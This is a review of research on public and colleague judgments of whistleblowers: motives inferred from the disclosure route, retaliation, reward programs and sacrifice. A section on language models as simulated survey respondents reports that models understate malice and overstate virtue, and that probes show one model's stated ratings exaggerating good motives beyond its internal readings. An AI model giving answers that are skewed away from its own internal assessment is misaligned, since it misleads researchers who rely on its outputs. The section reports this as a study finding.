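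Participants who had cheated may have kept quiet to protect their self-image, as in Monin's account, but they also had a simpler reason, since telling the researcher about one false claim might have led him to check theirs. The experiment also measured whether people would report, not what they thought of someone who did. Rullo and colleagues cite surveys that come closer to measuring judgment, in which students who had cheated more in the past were more inclined to regard whistleblowing as disloyal.

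### Shunned by honest groups

Even people who have done nothing wrong can dislike whistleblowers. *Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could lie for personal gain and fellow group members could report them. When the groups were fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, even if nobody in the group lied.

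Guilt or fear of exposure can't easily explain why honest groups avoided people who report others. Perhaps their members wanted to keep the option of lying later. They may also have expected such people to be unpleasant company or to make false accusations. Whatever the reason, avoiding them makes lying safer, because the risk of being reported was what made it unprofitable.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024) describes research by Berry, Silver and Shaw in which people saw employees who turned in coworkers for immoral conduct as more moral and as better leaders. This is consistent with the shunning of whistleblowers, because judging someone's character is a different decision from choosing a group member. A manager may sincerely praise a whistleblower's integrity and still prefer to hire someone else, because he would have to work with her and she might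 report him next. The public can admire her without having to decide whether to work with her.

Players in a laboratory game cannot get to know each other as colleagues do. After ten years in a job, a real whistleblower may have friends to turn to or may have made enemies.

### Retaliation at work

Evidence from real workplaces mostly concerns what happens to whistleblowers rather than what colleagues think of them. Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, surveyed people about the retaliation they perceived. Women perceived more of it than men, according to a release by INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

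A survey of this kind can pick up treatment that leaves no official record, such as colleagues who stop inviting someone to lunch, but it cannot establish that each setback was a punishment. A whistleblower who misses a promotion may blame her report even though the other candidate was better, and her manager may deny a reprisal that happened.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, did less than one might expect. The prospect of a better reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists covering large cases. If the public does admire employees who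 expose fraud, they do not seem to benefit much from that admiration.

This sample is good for studying how known frauds came out, but much less suitable for estimating how often companies punish whistleblowers, because it omits every fraud that stayed hidden. It misses employees who were fired before anyone took them seriously, which makes retaliation look rarer than it is. It also misses employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem and thanked them, which makes retaliation look more common than it is. Nobody knows which omission matters more. Whistleblowers at small firms are also absent.

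Even an accurate retaliation rate would not measure colleagues' opinions. One manager can fire a whistleblower whom everyone else in the office respects. He may not dislike her either, and may fire her to warn others to keep quiet. Colleagues can also despise a whistleblower but have little power to punish her.

### Putting the same case to insiders and outsiders

Retaliation studies and polls in which the public praises famous whistleblowers involve different cases, so comparing them doesn't show that colleagues judge the same act more harshly than the public does. Whistleblowers become famous partly because they revealed something that many people cared about, while most reports at work concern matters that never reach the news. Outsiders might think no better of those reports than colleagues do.

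Few studies directly compare how colleagues and the public judge the same act. Monin and colleagues had participants and observers rate the same person in their first three studies, but he was a rebel, not a whistleblower. The third study by Pacilli and colleagues did concern whistleblowers and varied how much the setting mattered to the observer. Together, these studies make it likely that an observer's position affects how they judge the same facts, but they do not establish how large the difference is in a real workplace. Brotzeller and colleagues asked respondents to imagine being the whistleblower's colleagues, but this is a weak substitute for studying real colleagues because the respondents had nothing to lose if the imaginary insurance company got into trouble.

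There is the least evidence on colleagues who knew nothing about the wrongdoing. They have no guilty conscience, so do-gooder derogation gives them little reason to resent the whistleblower, but they are still harmed if the company loses customers or closes a plant. In a large company they may be most of the workforce, and how they treat the whistleblower probably affects her daily life more than the opinion of the few who were involved.

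## The route of disclosure and the motives it suggests

A whistleblower usually has some choice about whom to tell. Suppose two pharmacists each discover that their chain sells expired medicine. One emails the compliance department and the other calls a journalist. Both want to protect patients, but other people can't see their motives, and some will suspect that the second pharmacist wanted attention or revenge.

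Brotzeller and colleagues argue that guesses about motive explain much of the disagreement about whistleblowers. They propose that observers infer a whistleblower's motive from the route of disclosure, then judge the person's character by that motive. They tested the idea in three German studies. The first collected the motives people suggested unprompted, and the other two measured how those motives and judgments of character changed with the route.

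### Four motives

In Study 1, 201 people each read one of the four versions of the story about Stephan, the insurance employee who finds out that colleagues have misadvised customers. They wrote in their own words why they thought he had acted as he did. Two coders who did not know the research question then sorted the answers, and they could assign several motives to the same answer. Four motives were common:

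| Motive | What the observer thinks the person wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | To help others | 52% |
| Individualistic | To benefit himself | 36% |
| Deontic | To do what is right | 31% |
| Competitive | To harm others | 12% |

The researchers had expected three of these motives from earlier work on how people explain forgiveness and punishment. The coders added the deontic motive because many answers did not fit the other three. Unlike the prosocial motive, it does not depend on anyone benefiting. A nurse has a prosocial motive if she reports a colleague to protect patients, and a deontic one if she reports him because she thinks covering up is wrong, whoever it affects.

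The percentages cover all four versions of the story, including the one in which Stephan kept quiet. Self-interest was the most common explanation for his silence, so the 36% overstates how often people suspected him of self-interest when he reported. Nobody thought he had kept quiet because it was the right thing to do. When he reported, the most common explanation was a wish to help, followed by a wish to do what was right, then self-interest, and finally malice. That order was the same for all three routes.

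The figures depend on who codes the answers. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had a language model code the same answers using the original instructions. The model coded 72 to 74% of the answers about internal reports and reports to authorities as showing a deontic motive, compared with at most 46% for the original coders. With this coding, duty became a more common explanation for internal reports than concern for others. Malice remained rare, at 8.5% to 16.3% depending on the version.

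### The penalty for going to the press

Studies 2 and 3 used a new story. Participants imagined being a physician at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, had billed a health insurer for treatments that had not taken place as described. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, found out and either told nobody or told the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed with 12 statements about Bauer's motives, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others". They also rated Bauer on 16 traits, including honest, fair, courageous and loyal, and the average of these ratings served as a moral character judgment.

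Study 3 is the stronger of the two, with 742 participants and hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Brotzeller and colleagues showed the average motive ratings only in a chart, but Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, calculated them from the published data:

| What Dr Bauer did | Moral character | Deontic | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
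|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 4.07 | 5.09 | 3.42 | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Report to authorities | 3.87 | 4.86 | 3.16 | 2.67 | 2.29 |
| Disclosure to the press | 2.83 | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.68 | 3.74 |
| Silence | 2.64 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 1.88 |

Participants rated Bauer's character only 0.20 lower when the report went to the authorities than when it stayed inside the hospital, but a further 1.04 lower when it went to a newspaper. Brotzeller and colleagues' planned test compared internal reports with the two outside routes combined. They correctly conclude that people prefer internal whistleblowers to those who go outside, but most of the difference comes from the reports to the newspaper. Some definitions, such as Jubb's, separate whistleblowing from internal complaints, whereas these participants distinguished more sharply between telling the authorities and telling the press.

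The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so participants on average slightly disagreed that a physician who went to the newspaper had good moral traits. They rated that physician only 0.19 points higher than one who did nothing about the fraud. This gap is just short of statistical significance, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

Study 2 had only 125 participants but found the same order, with ratings of 4.34 for the internal report, 4.05 for the authorities, 3.38 for the press and 2.70 for silence. The gap between the authorities and the press was smaller than in Study 3, at 0.67, and the physician who went to the press was rated clearly higher than the one who stayed silent. The studies differed in several ways that might explain this. Participants in Study 2 were about 16 years younger on average, and far more of them were students. The story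 also described the fraud as recent, whereas participants in Study 3 heard about it some time afterwards.

Other research has found less favorable views of people who speak up. Ethical Systems, a nonprofit that applies research to business ethics, describes work by Wellman and colleagues in which people saw employees without a leadership position as more hostile and unfriendly if they spoke up about unethical activity than if they kept quiet. People also saw slightly more malice in an internal report than in silence in Study 3 (2.13 against 1.88), though not in Study 2. Observers can apparently find a person who reports a little hostile and still think much better of her character than of a bystander's.

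An average of 16 traits can also hide mixed feelings. Several of the traits, such as kind, forgiving and cooperative, concern warmth, and a physician who gives a colleague's name to a newspaper is unlikely to score well on those. A participant who found Bauer brave but unkind would give a middling average, as would one with no strong opinion.

### How motives connect the route to the judgment

To find out whether motives explain the press penalty, Brotzeller and colleagues used mediation analysis. This method splits an effect into the part that runs through some intermediate factor, here the motives people attributed to Bauer, and the part that does not. Converted into points on the six-point scale, their results divide the 1.04-point gap between the authorities and the press as follows:

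| Part of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Less belief that Bauer wanted to do what was right | 0.44 |
| More belief that Bauer wanted to harm others | 0.22 |
| Less belief that Bauer wanted to help others | 0.10 |
| More belief that Bauer acted out of self-interest | about 0.02 |
| Not explained by any of the four motives | 0.26 |

Doubt about the whistleblower's sense of duty hurt perceptions of their character more than suspicion of malice did. The deontic rating fell from 4.86 to 3.49 when the recipient changed from the authorities to the newspaper, and it was more closely tied to the character rating than any other motive was.

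In the same analysis, reporting by any route raised the average character rating by roughly 0.7 points over silence because participants saw more duty in it, but they also saw more malice, which reduced that gain by about 0.1. Perceived concern for others made no reliable difference. Participants thought the silent physician wanted to help almost as much as the physicians who reported, perhaps because they thought Bauer was trying to help Schmitt.

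Surprisingly, perceived self-interest had practically no connection with ratings of Bauer's character once the analysis accounted for perceived malice and duty. People did suspect more self-interest when Bauer went to the newspaper (3.68, against 2.67 for the authorities), and those who suspected more gave lower character ratings. But they also tended to see more malice and less duty. Two readers who both believe that Bauer wanted to do the right thing and meant Schmitt no harm would be expected to give similar ratings, even if only one of them thinks that Bauer also enjoyed the attention. This result may not apply to whistleblowers who collect a reward, because nobody in the story paid Bauer.

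The 0.26 points not explained by motives could reflect the consequences people expected, which are the other half of Atkinson and colleagues' account. A participant might accept that Bauer meant well but think it irresponsible to frighten patients with a newspaper story about one doctor's invoices.

Motives also help to explain why people who read the same version disagreed. Which of the four versions someone had read accounted for 36% of the variation in character ratings. Adding the motives each person attributed to Bauer raised this to 66%, so motives accounted for nearly half of the variation that the route had left unexplained. For example, two people who both read that Bauer went to the newspaper may rate Bauer differently because one thinks it was a matter of conscience and the other thinks it was an attempt to ruin Schmitt.

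The 66% probably overstates how much motives matter in real cases. Agreeing that Bauer "wanted to act in accordance with moral values" is close to agreeing that Bauer is principled, so some of the connection comes from asking nearly the same question twice. Brotzeller and colleagues acknowledge that both scales concern morality. They also point out that participants knew nothing else about Bauer, and expect weaker connections in real cases, where people have more information.

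### Whether motives cause the judgment

The researchers randomly assigned the route, so the experiment is good evidence that the route changed both the motives people saw and their judgment of character. They measured the perceived motives but did not assign them, so the experiment is much weaker evidence that those motives caused the judgment. Mediation analysis cannot rule out that some participants disliked Bauer for going to the newspaper and then explained their dislike by assuming a bad motive.

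A better test would be to tell participants the whistleblower's motive. Richardson and McGlynn describe an experiment by Richardson and Garner (2019) that presented whistleblowers as either altruistic or selfish. Fraternity and sorority members found the altruistic ones more likeable, legitimate and credible. Richardson and McGlynn do not report the same result for the university alumni who also took part. The experiment supports the idea that motives affect judgments, but selfishness contributed almost nothing to the press penalty. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with duty and malice, the two motives that contributed most. Brotzeller and colleagues suggest describing the whistleblower's reputation, for instance as caring or selfish, while also varying the route.

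The choice of participants also limits how far the experiment's results apply to the public. Those in Study 3 were volunteers from a German online panel, with an average age of 49, and 64% were women. They imagined working on the same team as Bauer and Schmitt. A newspaper story about billing fraud would embarrass the hospital they imagined working for, so they may have judged Bauer more harshly than an outside reader would, though perhaps less harshly than real colleagues would.

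Study 3 also had a problem with the questions that checked whether participants had understood the story as intended. Participants were asked how likely the compliance department, the authorities and a newspaper were to act on the fraud. The answers followed the expected pattern in Study 2, but in Study 3 only one of the three did. The researchers blame a change that made the questions harder to understand, which is plausible, especially as participants also had to pass separate comprehension questions to be included.

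Finally, the disclosure targeted one colleague, not the hospital. A national newspaper story would humiliate Schmitt whatever Bauer wanted, so participants could easily assume that Bauer went to the press for that purpose. If the hospital's management had ordered the false billing, going to the press would look less like an attack on an individual, and the penalty might be smaller.

### When internal reports fail

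The press whistleblower in these experiments is unusual. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* states that the great majority of employees who report wrongdoing tell someone inside the organization and do not want to cause bad publicity. When organizations punish or discourage such reports, bad practices typically get worse until someone feels she has to go to the press or a government agency. Bauer went straight to a national newspaper, and nothing in the story suggested that the hospital or the authorities would have ignored a complaint.

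The press penalty may therefore be partly a penalty for skipping the obvious first step of reporting internally. Suppose an engineer at a railway company reports faulty brakes to her manager three times, receives a formal warning for it, and then calls a reporter. Observers then have an innocent explanation for the call, that nothing else had worked. If they infer motives from the route, they should see more duty and less malice in her call than if she had gone to the reporter first.

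But the warning also gives her a reason to want revenge. An observer who already doubts her may decide that she went to the press to get back at her manager, who has an interest in encouraging that view. It is hard to predict which explanation most people would prefer, but it would probably depend on whether the company ignored or punished her, since only punishment gives her an obvious grudge.

Brotzeller and colleagues recommend testing this sequence, but no published experiment seems to compare going straight to the press with doing so after internal reports have failed. Such an experiment should also include an employee who reports internally, gets nowhere and gives up. She is the natural comparison for the engineer, who by then can no longer fix the problem through her manager. If observers admire this employee as much as the engineer, they are rewarding the attempt and do not care much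 whether the report worked.

Even if failed reports remove the penalty, a whistleblower benefits only when people hear about the reports. A news story may focus on what she revealed and mention her three emails to management in the last paragraph, or not at all. The company may also deny receiving them.

Whistleblowers who are viewed less favorably for going to the press may have few alternatives. The law article *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why* argues that the "disfavor and distrust" facing media whistleblowers conflict with society's aim of exposing misconduct. The press can publish information that those responsible for acting on it have ignored, and it can help whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

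Theories of heroism predict admiration for people who take this route. Richardson and McGlynn considered making the route a separate condition for hero status but included it under risk, because they argue that people who report externally face more danger. By that reasoning, Bauer should have looked most heroic after going to the newspaper. But participants were not told that Bauer faced any danger, and they may not have thought of it. Telling them that the hospital had fired Bauer would test whether visible risk can offset the suspicion this route raises.

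### Evidence from the wider public

Studies that asked the public about whistleblowers in general had similar findings. *Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing* (Heumann, Friedes and colleagues, 2016) combined a statewide US opinion poll with a laboratory experiment. The experiment took participants through a scenario in several stages and measured whether they supported an employee's protest actions and whether they considered the employee a whistleblower. According to Richardson and McGlynn, public support fell as reports moved from internal to external targets, and Brown (2017) also found that the public viewed internal reports to designated authorities more favorably than reports to external targets such as the news media.

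These results make it less likely that the German preference for internal reports comes only from imagining oneself as a colleague. They are less useful for showing where support falls. If "external" covers both a regulator and a newspaper, the fall could come entirely from the newspaper, as it nearly did in Study 3, or it could begin with any report outside the organization. The difference matters because an employee who fears that people will think badly of her for contacting a regulator may be worrying about disapproval that is mostly directed at people who go to the press.

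Heumann and colleagues also found that people thought worse of the employee's motive when it involved self-interest. This is closer to Richardson and Garner's result than to Brotzeller and colleagues' finding that self-interest had no connection with character once they accounted for the other motives. The studies may not disagree, because learning that someone acted selfishly can also make people doubt that she cared about doing right.

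### Language models as survey respondents

Because surveys are expensive, some researchers now ask language models to answer as if they were members of the public. Wu and Dreher tested this approach with the story about Dr Bauer. Five models each produced 200 sets of answers for every route in each of the two versions of the story. For each set, the researchers told the model to answer as a person from Germany with a given age, gender and student status, chosen to resemble the human participants.

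The table compares the character ratings from the models with those from the people in Study 3.

| | Internal report | Report to authorities | Disclosure to the press | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.07 | 3.87 | 2.83 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.66 | 4.66 | 4.36 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 5.02 | 4.94 | 4.50 | 2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 4.29 | 3.70 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.08 | 5.12 | 4.56 | 4.04 |
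| gpt-oss-120b | 4.87 | 4.88 | 4.52 | 2.27 |

The models ranked the options in broadly the same order as people did. All five rated silence lowest and going to the press below the other two ways of reporting. A researcher who cared only about the order might conclude that the models could replace the 742 people.

People rated someone who went to the press 1.04 points lower than someone who went to the authorities, but the gap in the models' ratings was only 0.30 to 0.59 points. People rated the newspaper's source barely higher than the silent physician, whereas the source scored at least 1.28 points higher in four of the five models. A campaign group that relied on these models would be far too optimistic about how people react to someone who goes to the press.

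The models also attributed different motives than people did. For the disclosure to the press, people rated the wish to harm others at 3.74, but the models' ratings ranged from 1.40 to 2.21. People rated the wish to help others at 2.66, while every model rated it at least 3.61 and four rated it above 4.7. In four of the five models, the competitive motive was less closely connected with the character judgment than in people.

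These models are no longer among the most capable, and newer ones might not have the same problem, so Wu and Shi also tested Google's Gemma 4 12B and four newer Claude models from Anthropic. All five attributed more concern for others and less malice to a whistleblower than people did. The gaps varied a good deal, and the Claude models' ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of the human ratings for internal reports and reports to authorities.

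#### Where the kinder motives come from

A model might give low ratings for malice because its training discourages accusing people, even though its internal activity reflects the same suspicion a human reader would have. Wu and Shi looked for this in Gemma, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that stated a different motive. They used these texts to train linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from the model's internal activity how strongly a motive is present. They then compared the probe's estimate with the model's rating at the same moment.

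Gemma's ratings and internal readings for self-interest and malice were both low and did not reliably differ, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, its ratings were clearly higher than the internal readings. Apparently, Gemma did not detect most of the malice that people saw, and its answers exaggerated the good motives. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and a probe may miss information that the model stores in another form.

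Wu and Shi also had Gemma explain Stephan's behavior in its own words. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a competitive motive, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% for people. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised the figure to between 55 and 93%, while a sentence of similar length about him moving an armchair left it at 7% or less. The model could therefore attribute malice but rarely did so unless the story supplied a reason, whereas some people suspected malice without one.

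Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded the answers for this comparison, and Wu received support from an Anthropic research program. Wu and Shi state that the company had no role in the study. The model's coding of the human answers correlated at .91 with the original coders' percentages, though it found duty more often.

#### What language models can replace

Vignette experiments on motives work because the story leaves the motive open and readers infer it. Language models seem to infer motives differently from people, and they are worst at reproducing the suspicion that leads people to call a whistleblower a traitor. A researcher could still use them to plan a study, for example to test several wordings of a story before paying for human participants. But they would be a poor way to find out how many people hold a negative view, or why.

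Asking the same model more times does not help much, because its answers vary so little that 200 of them are closer to one person answering 200 times than to 200 people who disagree. Gemini gave the highest possible rating on all three duty questions in every answer about internal reports and reports to authorities. Changing the age of the imaginary respondent by 16 years, roughly the gap between the two human samples, moved the motive ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10.

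Wu and Shi suggest that researchers could correct the exaggerated good motives by adjusting the model's answers to match human data. They do not think this would work for the missing malice, because the model's internal signal for it is weak. They also tried to correct Gemma by altering its internal activity. They could bring any one motive close to the human average, but each change shifted the other motives as well, and none reproduced the whole human pattern. Any such correction requires human answers for comparison, so a researcher studying a new kind of whistleblower would still have to survey people first.

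## Money, self-interest and personal sacrifice

In Brotzeller and colleagues' story, nobody paid Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud, and nothing suggested that Bauer lost anything by it. A few real whistleblowers collect millions of dollars, while others lose their careers. Observers can treat either outcome, like the route of disclosure, as a clue to why the person came forward.

### Self-interest and the word "whistleblower"

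People seem to treat a good motive as part of what makes someone a whistleblower. In the experiment by Heumann and colleagues, respondents were less likely to classify an employee as a whistleblower when self-interest was involved. The respondents' standard was stricter than the definitions by Near and Miceli and by Jubb, which do not require a good motive. The researchers also randomly varied the employee's gender, the type of action the employee protested against, and the sector (public or private), but none of these made a significant difference.

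People can decline to call someone a whistleblower without condemning her. If a warehouse worker complains that her employer has been underpaying her and 200 colleagues, a respondent may support her fully but call it a pay dispute. The finding matters more for interpreting surveys, because if people reserve the word for the selfless, a poll about "whistleblowers" may show more goodwill than an employee with something to gain would receive.

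### Reward programs

Governments have long paid informers. Latson's *For Whom The Whistle Blows* recounts that in 695 King Wihtred of Kent introduced a fine for working on the Sabbath and promised half of it to whoever reported the offender. The US Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army by passing off sawdust as gunpowder. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

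The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added reward programs at two financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their tip. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, pays people who report tax evasion.

Paying whistleblowers probably exposes more fraud. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales in which employees exposed 41% of frauds in industries where they could be paid under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. British regulators were unconvinced and in 2014 strongly advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers.

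A reward can hurt a whistleblower's reputation because it makes her motive harder to judge. Suppose 30 employees at different hospitals each discover a fraud. Ten would report it for nothing, and the other 20 only for money. Without a reward, only the ten come forward, all out of conscience. With a reward, all 30 come forward, and an observer who knows nothing else about them should think that any one of them probably did it for the money. The ten who would have reported the fraud anyway now look worse, even though they acted no differently.

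A reward could backfire. Someone who would have reported fraud partly to earn people's respect might keep quiet if she expected them to think she did it for the money. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces another reason for acting.

### Heroes and mercenaries

Duane Windsor, a management professor at Rice University quoted in Latson's article, acknowledges that some people find whistleblowing less noble, or "even mercenary", when it is rewarded. He disagrees and argues that society needs both paid and unpaid whistleblowers. Frauds are becoming more complicated, so regulators increasingly depend on insiders to find them. He also thinks cash awards are appropriate because whistleblowing is so risky.

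The argument from usefulness is a good case for reward programs, but it does not show that the people who collect the money are admirable. Someone can be glad that an informer exposed a fraud and still think he did it out of greed. Windsor's point about risk is a better reply to the charge that whistleblowers are mercenary. If an accountant will never work in her industry again, an award that replaces her lost salary is closer to compensation than to profit.

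Critics also worry that rewards encourage dishonesty. According to Latson, England phased out its bounty laws partly because some informers had entrapped people or lied to get their share of the fine. Modern programs reduce this temptation by paying only when a tip leads to a penalty. Beri and Baker (2026) report in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to only 47 whistleblowers. Some of those awards may have been for earlier tips, but most tips clearly do not lead to an award.

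Windsor teaches his students about two whistleblowers who fared very differently. Sherry Hunt told the US government about mortgage fraud at Citigroup and received $30 million of the $158 million settlement. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, about accounting fraud. She received no reward and became an outcast at the company, and the chief financial officer tried to have her fired. The women also reported through different channels and worked for different companies, so the cases do not show how payment affects a whistleblower's reputation.

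### A game with rewards and an audience

Butler and colleagues designed their game, in which employees could report a law-breaking manager, to test whether rewards and public judgment affect willingness to report. They recruited 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six participants played the public and the others formed firms of three.

The members of each firm first did team-building tasks, such as guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture, and each earned money if any of them answered correctly. The tasks were meant to create some loyalty to the firm and seem to have worked, since firm members cooperated more in a later game than members of the public did.

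In the game, the manager could double the firm's shared fund either by solving at least eight of 12 multiplication problems or by breaking the law, which took $1 from each member of the public. The employees shared the proceeds, so they stood to gain from the fraud. Reporting it cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

The researchers varied three features of the game:

- **Reward:** in some sessions, a whistleblower received $5, which turned the $2.50 cost into a $2.50 profit.
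- **Public judgment:** in some sessions, each member of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, frowning or neutral face, or no message. The messages were free and did not affect anyone's earnings.
- **Visible harm:** in some sessions, the public knew that law-breaking cost them money. In others, they knew that managers could break the law, but not that they would pay for it.

The table shows the percentage of employees who chose to report:

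| | No reward, no messages | Reward, no messages | No reward, messages | Reward, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden from the public | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible to the public | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. The exception was when the public could see the harm but could not send messages. Butler and colleagues had not expected this. One of their speculations is that visible harm gives employees a moral reason to report, which a payment then weakens.

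When the harm was hidden, fewer employees reported it if the public could send them messages judging their decision, with or without a reward. Neither drop is statistically significant individually, but together they suggest that employees feared looking like snitches to people who did not know they had been cheated. When the harm was visible, the possibility of receiving messages made no real difference without a reward, but with one it raised reporting from 21% to 57%. If employees had expected the public to despise paid whistleblowers, being judged for reporting in return for a reward should have made them less likely to report.

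Each version of the game had only about 26 employees, so the individual percentages are imprecise. The finding that rewards increase reporting is much better supported than any explanation of how rewards interact with public judgment.

### How the public judged paid whistleblowers

The employees' choices show only how they expected the public to react. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, an earlier version of the paper based on 324 participants, also reported the public's messages. These are the percentages who sent a smiling face:

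| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden from the public | 58% | 83% |
| Harm visible to the public | 33% | 72% |

Paid whistleblowers received more approval than unpaid ones, the opposite of what we would expect if payment made them seem mercenary. The researchers suggest that people take an official reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do. The public may also have felt that someone who reported wrongdoing should not lose money for doing so.

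Visible harm did not increase approval. Only 6% of the public sent a frowning face, so employees who kept quiet for fear of disapproval were probably too pessimistic.

This is the closest existing test of how a reward affects observers' opinions, but only 54 people could send messages, and the difference was statistically significant only when the harm was visible. A smiling face also shows approval of what someone did, not a judgment of her character. Above all, the reward was only $5, and observers who approve of a whistleblower who makes a profit of $2.50 might still be suspicious of one who receives $30 million.

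After the game, participants judged four real cases, involving Edward Snowden, Enron, the bank UBS and the hospital company Tenet. They found the whistleblower's decision least acceptable in the Enron case, where there was no financial reward, and most acceptable in the Tenet case, where there was one. This is weak evidence because the cases differ in many other ways, but it does not support the idea that people automatically think less of a whistleblower who is paid.

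These results are compatible with those of Heumann and colleagues. Observers who know only that a reward was available to everyone can't be sure that a whistleblower acted for money, while those who read that an employee acted out of self-interest can be sure of the motive. Observers may give paid whistleblowers the benefit of the doubt until they learn that money was the reason. An experiment could test this by varying the size of the award and whether the whistleblower knew about it before reporting. It could also include a whistleblower who gives the money away.

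### Left-leaning and right-leaning participants

The 2017 paper also found a political difference. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and those below 5 counted as left-leaning. Only left-leaning employees responded to the possibility of public judgment. They reported less when the harm was hidden and more when it was visible, while right-leaning employees seemed to respond only to money.

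Because the researchers had not predicted this, they repeated part of the experiment with 153 students at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, where more students leaned right. Every version of the repeat included a reward. The possibility of messages had no overall effect, but it again affected left-leaning employees in the same two directions.

The replication makes the finding more credible than a single unexpected result would be, but the groups are still very small. Only 29% of the 70 employees in Dallas were left-leaning, or about 20 people spread across four versions of the game. Some estimated effects in the two samples exceed 90 percentage points. Effects that large are implausible and often result from dividing too few people into too many groups. The political difference is prominent in the abstract of the 2017 paper but absent from the 2020 abstract.

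The finding is about how much potential whistleblowers care about approval, not whether the left or the right approves of them more. Among the California students who played the role of the public, political leaning did not significantly affect approval. In Dallas, about 80% of left-leaning members of the public sent a smiling face, compared with 32% of right-leaning members, but only 24 people could send messages and the difference was not quite significant.

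### Personal sacrifice

Whistleblowers' motives should seem more convincing when they lose something by reporting, if profiting from it makes people doubt them. Atkinson and colleagues note that accepting personal risk to protect others is a common criterion for calling someone a hero.

Some of the whistleblowers whom Richardson and McGlynn interviewed described death threats, smear campaigns and false reports of child abuse. One woman, Laura, said that some of the most hurtful comments came from her own children, who blamed her because other people shunned them. By contrast, a man named Norman faced little retaliation because he had made it clear to his university that he would sue. Richardson and McGlynn expect people to see whistleblowers like Norman as less heroic.

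This would be a rather unfair way to judge people. Norman may have cared about the wrongdoing as much as Laura did and simply protected himself better. How much a whistleblower suffers depends heavily on her employer, so the same employee could look more heroic at a vindictive company than at a decent one. A loss is evidence of courage only if she knew she was risking it. Someone who expected thanks and lost her job was unlucky, but she did not knowingly take a risk.

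Suffering may not earn admiration if it achieves nothing. Richardson and McGlynn describe Vicky, who reported academic fraud by her university's athletic department. The university moved her to another position and the fraud continued. Richardson and McGlynn expect people to see a whistleblower like her as tragic or even foolish. They also expect people to think less of whistleblowers who say they would not do it again. They credit Heumann and colleagues with the idea that we want our "saints" to suffer.

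Even if sacrifice impresses people, which Richardson and McGlynn did not test, losing a career is good evidence against greed but not against spite. A vengeful employee may be willing to ruin himself to hurt his boss. In Brotzeller and colleagues' analysis, perceived malice lowered a whistleblower's character rating, while perceived self-interest made almost no difference by itself. People who suspect a whistleblower of holding a grudge may therefore not think much better of him for having suffered.

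Richardson and McGlynn cite Brown's (2017) warning that treating all whistleblowers as heroes lets their opponents discredit them by pointing to possible self-interest. A bank employee whom the press describes as selfless has more to lose if people discover she applied for a reward than one who openly said she wanted it.

### What actually motivates whistleblowers

Beri and Baker examined the motives of 30 whistleblowers in cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they used interviews and news articles to judge which motives were present. They recorded a motive only when the evidence was clear, so the figures are minimums:

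| Motive | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) |
| Grudge | 10 (33%) |
| Financial | 8 (27%) |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) |
| Social status | 1 (3%) |

Most of these people had little prospect of a reward. Only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them, and money may have been the sole motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57–67% of cases. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. These figures are ranges because the outcome was unclear in some cases.

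Whistleblowers have good reason to claim noble motives, which could bias the 87% figure. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this bias by consulting several points of view and comparing each whistleblower's incentives with those of others, such as colleagues who had kept quiet. They conclude that this bias does not explain their result.

These precautions help, but probably not enough. Several articles about one case may all rely on what the whistleblower told reporters, and the researchers preferred sources that included interviews with her. Beri also compiled the dataset himself, and someone else might have read the same evidence differently. A moral motive is also easy to find in almost any case of serious wrongdoing, because even a whistleblower who mainly wants revenge can usually say truthfully that the conduct was wrong.

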